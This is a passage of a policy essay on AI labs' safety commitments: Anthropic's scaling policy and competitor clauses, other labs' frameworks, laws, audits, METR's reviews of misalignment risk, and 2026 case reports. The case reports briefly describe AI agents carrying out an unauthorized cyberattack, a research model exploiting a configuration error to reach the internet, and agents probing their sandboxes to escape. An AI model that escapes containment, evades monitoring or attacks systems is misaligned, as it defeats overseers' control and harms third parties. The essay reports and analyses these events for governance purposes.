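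Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's policy used to start from a high level of protection, which the company could lower if its rivals did less. The policy now starts from a lower level, which the company will raise only if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters most when nobody knows much about what rivals are doing, which is usually the case.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

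Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on every leading developer, so one lab can't remove it by being careful. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if a single lab stopped while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. In the simple model's terms, Anthropic expected a competitive shock and rewrote its promise in advance.

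Another reason is that the old policy discouraged honest testing. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have obliged Anthropic to slow down for years. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and adds that he doesn't think Anthropic gave in to the pressure.

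The thresholds also proved harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, according to its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026). The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models came out before such studies could finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other labs to act, but evidence this weak was unlikely to do so.

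Many people had understood the pause as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Some critics go further, saying that Anthropic employees told them in conversation that the policy bound the company. If so, the footnote is a poor defense, because an implicit contract depends on what the other side has been led to believe, as Ford's managers understood. Karnofsky himself describes what Anthropic gave up as "implied unilateral commitments".

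Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher, they argued that training frontier models takes billions of dollars from investors and computing suppliers, who won't tolerate commitments that cut into returns. On their argument, even a sincere lab would have to behave like a profit maximizer to stay at the frontier.

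The prediction has held up fairly well. Anthropic dropped the promise that threatened its position and kept the safeguards that, by its own account, it could put in place at reasonable cost. But Hermle and Leicht blamed pressure from the people who fund labs, while Anthropic blames its rivals. Either pressure would have led to the same change in the policy, so we can't tell from the text which mattered more.

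Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to view it more favorably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They think that if it was going to use its escape clause anyway, it was better to admit this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't honor. They worry, though, that other labs will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

I find the case for candor stronger than the case that nothing was lost.

 

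Going ahead with a dangerous model would have been an obvious breach of the old policy, and the embarrassment might have deterred Anthropic. Under the new policy, Anthropic could publicly report that the risk was high, explain why it was going ahead anyway, and still comply fully.

### What rivals could oblige Anthropic to do

An appendix to the policy covers three situations in which Anthropic's obligations depend on its competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

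If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The clause therefore doesn't require a delay longer than Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic were eight months ahead and needed a year to make its models safe, it would wait for most of the eight months and then be free to carry on.

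If there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic must match their safeguards, and delay if necessary. But one careless or secretive competitor is enough to release Anthropic from this duty. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

In the remaining situation, a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything. This puts the Race to the Top in writing, but only for cheap practices that were likely to spread anyway.

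None of this requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is when the theory predicts that a lab will be most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and in April 2026 it clarified that the appendix doesn't prevent it from doing so, but that decision depends on its leaders' convictions.

### When is a model "highly capable"?

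Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI probably explains a doubling in the rate of progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to using nine times as much computing power, a doubled year is equivalent to using 81 times as much, because the second year's gain multiplies the first.

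In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking they hadn't.

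On November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that a day earlier Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true, but they leave it unclear whether the appendix already applies, because it covers highly capable models that Anthropic has, or will "imminently" develop.

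Meeting the threshold mostly commits Anthropic to research and monitoring, and doesn't require it to stop AI development. Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security projects, keep central records of its AI development, use AI to search those records for misconduct, and report on its progress.

Anthropic has since gone beyond the policy. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company announced a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models to improve later ones. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei hopes to formalize such steps "over time". Version 3.4 was still the current policy when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, so for now the company could drop these measures without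 amending the policy.

### Other labs' competitor clauses

Unlike Anthropic's appendix, which requires stronger safeguards, OpenAI's clause allows weaker ones. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. The public announcement is the most useful condition, because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the clause. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the others.

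Google DeepMind was less specific in its February 2025 framework. It wrote that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, which gives an outsider almost nothing to check.

Meta's framework of the same month had a less obvious kind of competitor clause. It reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a careless competitor releases a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model is no longer unique, and Meta's duties can loosen without Meta invoking any exception.

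xAI's framework of August 2025 included a rule that didn't mention rivals at all. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A fixed number makes a breach easy to spot, but xAI later argued that the rule didn't cover a model designed for coding. OpenAI has likewise called part of its own framework ambiguous in a dispute over which safeguards a model required. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model's release.

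### Who could stop a breach

The welfare employers that kept more of their promises under severe pressure tended to have stronger internal enforcement. The ratings in the table are rough judgments of Anthropic's arrangements, on a scale similar to the one Moriguchi used for those employers.

| Feature | Terms of version 3.4 | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the policy | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Intermediate |
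| Approving risky decisions | The chief executive and the officer usually decide; the board and the trust must sometimes approve too | Intermediate |
| Outside review | Mandatory for some reports; the trust can request more and must approve the reviewers | Intermediate |
| Staff reporting | Anonymous reports, protection from retaliation and quarterly updates to the board | High |
| Money set aside | None | Low |

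Anthropic's managers can't rewrite the policy alone, whereas GE's managers could change workers' benefits on their own. But the trust has no veto over changes, and Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so employees and outsiders may have no chance to object first.

The board and the trust must both approve the risk report when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This check is well placed, because a lab in a race will find that argument very convenient. In other cases, the board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards.

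Anthropic must get an outside review only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Reviewers can't have a financial stake in the company. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request reviews in other cases and to approve the choice of reviewer. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a review of whether it followed its own procedures, but this review doesn't cover whether its decisions were good.

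Even a reviewer with extensive access may not be able to tell the public much. Anthropic gave METR this access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

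Staff have the strongest protections. They can report a suspected breach to an Anthropic executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to a board member if the report is about that officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

But employees can only report what they know about. Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular security clearance. Version 3.4 gives most employees slightly less information. It guarantees at least 200 employees access to the unredacted reports, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information as reasons for the change. Outsiders get slightly more information, because the same version requires Anthropic to disclose every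 redaction in the public report.

The policy's biggest gap is funding, because it has nothing like GE's pension trust. It makes an officer responsible for overseeing "sufficient resources" but sets aside no money and sets no minimum budget. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. Under the current policy, if Anthropic cut safety research, it would immediately save the full amount.

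The roadmap relies instead on the embarrassment of missing a public goal. Anthropic sets the goals, grades itself and records any changes, and says it will try not to lower a goal just because it can't meet it. One goal was to build an internal system that gets past Anthropic's biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the outsiders paid to find weaknesses through its bug bounty program. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Another goal is a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Clear deadlines make failure easy to notice, but Anthropic chooses goals it thinks it can achieve.

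### What the law now backs

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. They must also regularly summarize the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic was taking in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

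New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are less than the cost of delaying a model, though a public lawsuit could hurt a company more than the fine.

The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion.

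Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The Code also comes closest to giving Anthropic's old promise legal backing, because signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the strength of the commitment still depends on the company.

A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic's detailed promises therefore remain voluntary. The legally binding framework is so vague that an auditor would probably find Anthropic had followed it.

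Japan's retirement allowance law of 1936 avoided this problem by setting minimum payments and letting firms with better plans keep them. But safety standards are harder to write than a table of payments. Gallagher cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's lack of detailed rules a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose the right standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but thinks companies shouldn't either. She points to financial accounting, where an expert body writes the standards under a regulator's supervision.

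So the laws mainly require companies to publish, report and follow whatever they have written. They don't require a lab to fund safety research at any particular level, and the American laws set no fixed point at which it must stop developing a model. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. If Congress did so, American labs' frameworks would be legally binding only where European law applied to them.

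## Audits: which commitments the labs have kept

California requires the largest AI developers to follow their own frameworks, but it is often hard to tell whether they do. Academics and nonprofits have done most of the checking so far, and they have to rely mainly on what the labs choose to publish.

### The White House pledges

The most systematic check covers the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration. Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They answered each question for each company using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, so work done privately earned nothing.

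Two of the researchers scored every question independently and agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. Random scoring would have produced agreement half the time, so the pledges evidently left a lot of room for interpretation. The team scored generously where the wording was vague. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

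The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). IBM scored 53 percent, Nvidia and Salesforce 50 each, and Cohere 43. Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI each scored 37 percent, and Apple, which signed last, scored 13. The paper gives two different scores for each of the other two companies, 37 and 47 percent for Palantir and 37 and 40 percent for Scale AI.

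The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45 percent. Signing early probably doesn't explain the gap, because Inflection signed in July but scored like the September group. The other six early signers all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the ten non-members. Most of the members are very large companies, and the forum publishes advice on how to carry out safety commitments.

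Scores varied even more between commitments than between these groups.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Testing by simulated attack (red-teaming) | 35% | 6 |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
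| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The two figures for weight security differ because the paper scores Palantir at zero in one place and 100 percent in another. Weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment with either figure. The highest score, for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models automatically got the points. But the eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84 percent, more than for any other commitment.

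### Profit or visibility?

Weight security scored worst, which seems to contradict the idea that labs keep the practices that pay. A lab's weights are its most valuable property, so a selfish lab would guard them.

But outsiders can't easily see how well a lab guards its weights, and a lab that described its defenses in detail might help a thief. Some signers also barely developed models. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how secure the weights were.

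Visibility can't explain all the results, though. Anyone can see what a company has published, so the items in the public reporting commitment are about equally visible. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and 15 listed inappropriate uses, but only five published safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues think the market clearly rewards companies for reporting capabilities. A list of inappropriate uses costs almost nothing and might help a company that gets sued. Safety evaluations cost more, and their results can embarrass the company.

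Bounties for reporting flaws are also easy to see, because they only work if people know about them. Yet half the companies scored zero on this commitment. That is hard to explain by visibility, and it also counts slightly against the profit explanation, since a bounty is a fairly cheap way to find weaknesses in a product. Companies may have worried more about what outsiders would find.

Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams, a practice that costs money and is hard to see from outside. So visibility seems to affect whether a company gets credit for a practice, and profit helps explain which visible practices are common.

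Five of the six Frontier Model Forum members published safety evaluations, and none of the ten other companies did. Another possible reason for this difference is that some of the ten had little testing to report, because they lacked the staff or weren't building frontier models.

The study also can't show how durable the practices were, because it describes companies at a single date, during a boom, and can't distinguish practices they adopted because of their pledges from those they would have had anyway. A survey of American factories in 1928 would have had the same limitations as a guide to what employers would do in 1932, during the Depression.

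### The AI Safety Index

A more recent assessment, the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies, including three Chinese ones. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and test results up to June 3, along with the companies' answers to a survey. The institute publishes the average grades and keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

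Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table shows the grades of the five American companies.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
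| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |

Small changes in the grades since the winter edition don't mean much. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the boundary, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. xAI's fall from a D to an F is more serious, because the reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

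The leading labs did best on information sharing and worst on existential safety, which concerns whether they could keep control of extremely capable AI. This fits the view that labs prefer cheap, visible practices to expensive ones, but most of the index measures whether the labs' precautions are good enough, not whether they have kept their promises. A lab could keep every promise and still get a D for existential safety, because nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably.

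The reviewers may also be harsher than most. Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. They include all three failing companies, so some of the gap may reflect how much the companies disclosed. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This objection is reasonable for some indicators, but Mistral also promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework and has not done so.

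Several of the recommendations concern internal enforcement. The index advises OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its Safety Advisory Group. The group has much the same weakness as General Electric's joint committees, where management always had the final say. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is fairly good, but the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which would discourage people from using the policy.

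### Moving the goalposts

The index's most direct evidence of labs abandoning commitments comes from its reviewers, who say Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The reviewers call this a "moving goalpost" and think it has undermined safety frameworks across the industry. If they are right, all four labs retreated from the most expensive promise they had made. Competition is a more likely reason than a shortage of money, at least for labs with revenue growing as fast as Anthropic's.

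Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, goes further and says companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. This is too broad a description of Anthropic's current policy, but it is fair for the case of a close race with a careless rival.

In a reply to another critic, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's changes as necessary for flexibility. His view that a lab has to be at the frontier to influence the others may be right, but it would also justify dropping almost any promise that became burdensome enough.

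The other reversal concerns military work. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses but gradually began to seek defense partnerships between 2024 and 2026, as xAI and Mistral were already doing. The reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Anthropic kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

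A ban on military work costs a lab little until the armed forces want to buy its models. As demand grew, the labs would have had to give up more revenue to keep their bans. They may also have changed their minds about whether such work was wrong. We can't tell from their conduct which reason led them to drop the bans, but they did so at about the time the bans became expensive.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

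An outside reviewer can learn more by reading a lab's unpublished material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend (misalignment).

The reviewers had less access than an auditor would normally want. They relied entirely on the internal version of the risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say its comments didn't change any of their conclusions.

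Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes several separate arguments, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at causing harm without getting caught, that they are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects all their behavior, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent some of the harm if they were misaligned in this way. The reviewers relied mostly on the models' limited abilities, the argument that weakens as models improve. The risk could therefore become much higher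 even if Anthropic keeps doing exactly what it did in July.

The reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after they read the internal report. It included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made the monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had reached a similar verdict on a different part of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. Anthropic argued there that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed from the report's evidence alone. That evidence included a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to support the conclusion. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

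The February review did have some effect. METR published a second version in anticipation of Anthropic's corrections, and expected the company to revise the public report accordingly. So an outside reviewer can correct a lab's mistakes without the power to punish it, at least when the corrections require little of the lab.

Anyone can verify that Anthropic has kept its promise to publish risk reports. The quality of their reasoning is harder to judge, and METR found it lacking both times. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought the Trust should at least request one next time.

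Anthropic has since opened up further, giving METR employee-level access to its internal systems in October, as Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026). But when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

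### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem over four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would be only 2 percent of the total if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold. But the pledge was much more specific than the "sufficient resources" in the labs' joint commitments.

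The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests and that its allocation never came close to 20 percent.

OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its other research. Sam Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Neither OpenAI nor Altman said how much computing power the team had received. The four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI could argue that alignment work elsewhere in the company counts toward the total. OpenAI most likely broke the promise as the team understood it, but outsiders can't prove this without figures that only OpenAI has.

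Every other team at OpenAI also wanted computing power, so the pledge became harder to keep as competition intensified. OpenAI had nothing like General Electric's pension trust, so its managers could reassign computing power at any time. The people who noticed could only complain or leave, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI had not put them in place. SB 53 had taken effect a month earlier, so violating the framework could also have been illegal.

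OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy but acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Critics replied that the framework didn't state the autonomy condition, and that OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy.

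OpenAI may well have meant the rule the way it described, but it could have clarified the wording before releasing the model. When Anthropic relaxed its security standard in May 2025, it at least revised its written policy, so critics could see what had changed.

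## Case reports: labs under competitive, political and financial pressure

OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the wording of one rule, and the company lost little. Some other decisions in 2026 involved much larger sacrifices. Between them, Anthropic and OpenAI gave up military work, training time and release dates, and there was more than one possible reason for each decision.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

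When Anthropic would not drop its limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the government told federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon went further and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from military contracts. Governments normally use such labels against suppliers they suspect of spying or sabotage.

The direct loss was small. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, a little more than the company took in per day in the third quarter of 2026. The designation could do more damage by scaring off other customers, especially those that also sell to the military.

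The government made two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*) and accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

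That reasoning could affect any other lab that keeps control of its safeguards after a sale, because that control gives the lab some influence over how the model behaves. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.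 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The designation still stood when he wrote on November 20, because the court had not announced a decision.

Anthropic has kept both limits throughout. Conviction is the obvious explanation, but commercial interest could also explain it. Military sales were a small part of its business, and giving in would have upset researchers who joined because of its principles. A supplier that yields to one demand may also face more.

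These commercial reasons would have applied to some extent at Google and OpenAI, whose staff also protested. Yet both companies were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. So either Anthropic's leaders cared more about the limits, or its reputation was worth more to it. The case is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic will accept losses to keep these two promises, but weak evidence about its other promises, since it had already relaxed its earlier ban on military work.

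### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had slowed the training of its most advanced models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the slowdown to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July and to early evidence that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

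OpenAI described several separate measures that news reports tended to conflate. Immediately after the hack, it stopped running frontier models in its research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each type of work before restarting it. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, while OpenAI trained and tested at a smaller scale.

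The company said that all this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't give a total. Experts quoted in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) guessed that the computing needed to investigate the hack cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is tiny for a company with billions in quarterly revenue, and the lost training time probably mattered more. OpenAI also took on a lasting expense: other programs now monitor its models during much of their training and testing, which takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

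OpenAI did all this from a weak competitive position. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI's revenue grew 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion, and that some shareholders were disappointed. We would expect a lab in that position to take more risks, based on both the simple theory and the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han.

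OpenAI may have paused frontier training partly because escaping agents were a danger to the company itself. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. A purely selfish lab might also have paused to fix that problem.

OpenAI's written framework may also have made a difference. Forlini reports that the framework committed OpenAI to pause development when a model reached the Critical level, and that the company had never before paused development for safety reasons. OpenAI applied the rule on preliminary evidence that Astra "may" qualify, a more cautious reading than in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where it settled an ambiguity in its own favor. But it continued some training of Astra under stricter controls, so it's debatable whether it fully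 kept the promise to pause.

A less flattering explanation is that the training was going badly. Liu quotes skeptics who wondered whether safety would become the standard excuse for a disappointing run, and notes that outsiders can hardly tell a delay for safety from one caused by poor results. There is no direct evidence for this explanation, and the hack was real. Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones, so customers wouldn't notice much at first.

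OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Before resuming on October 1, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The incident came so soon after the August overhaul that it suggests the earlier fixes were incomplete. The repeated pause also suggests that OpenAI was willing to stop more than once, at least right after something had gone wrong.

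### The calls for a slowdown

Altman promised in August that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" until the industry agreed on shared safety standards (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). On September 12, the leaders of four rival labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. Amodei published an essay that morning calling for AI development to be paced. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct that evening (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

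None of these statements named a speed, a date or a penalty, so a lab could endorse the idea without changing its plans. The 1929 wage pledge was nearly as vague, though it did at least specify that companies should not cut wages. The theory gives little reason to expect such statements to restrain anyone by themselves, but they might make each lab more likely to believe that the others would slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, that belief can be enough to make a lab slow down too when the shared danger is fairly high.

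OpenAI made the only concrete sacrifice reported that day. Altman said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company. He may have meant it, but OpenAI also had large losses and was growing more slowly than Anthropic, so it wasn't an ideal time to sell shares.

The timing may also have been political. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and legislators were pressing for action on AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the calls for a slowdown were a bid for favorable regulation or an election stunt.

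Amodei had already limited how far he would go, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. This applies the competitor clauses in the labs' frameworks to a whole country, and it has the same weakness, because nobody knows exactly how large the lead is.

On September 18, subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that statements by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press. American courts generally don't treat similar behavior by rivals as illegal unless the rivals agreed to it, so the plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement beyond the fact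 that the four leaders posted on the same day.

Even a weak suit could discourage coordination, because the labs' lawyers will presumably advise them to say less to each other about their plans. A lab that is willing to slow down only if its rivals do would then find it harder to check whether they are slowing down. A reluctant lab could also cite the suit as a respectable reason for not joining an agreement. The suit does not prevent any lab from slowing down alone.

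### Anthropic's six-week delay

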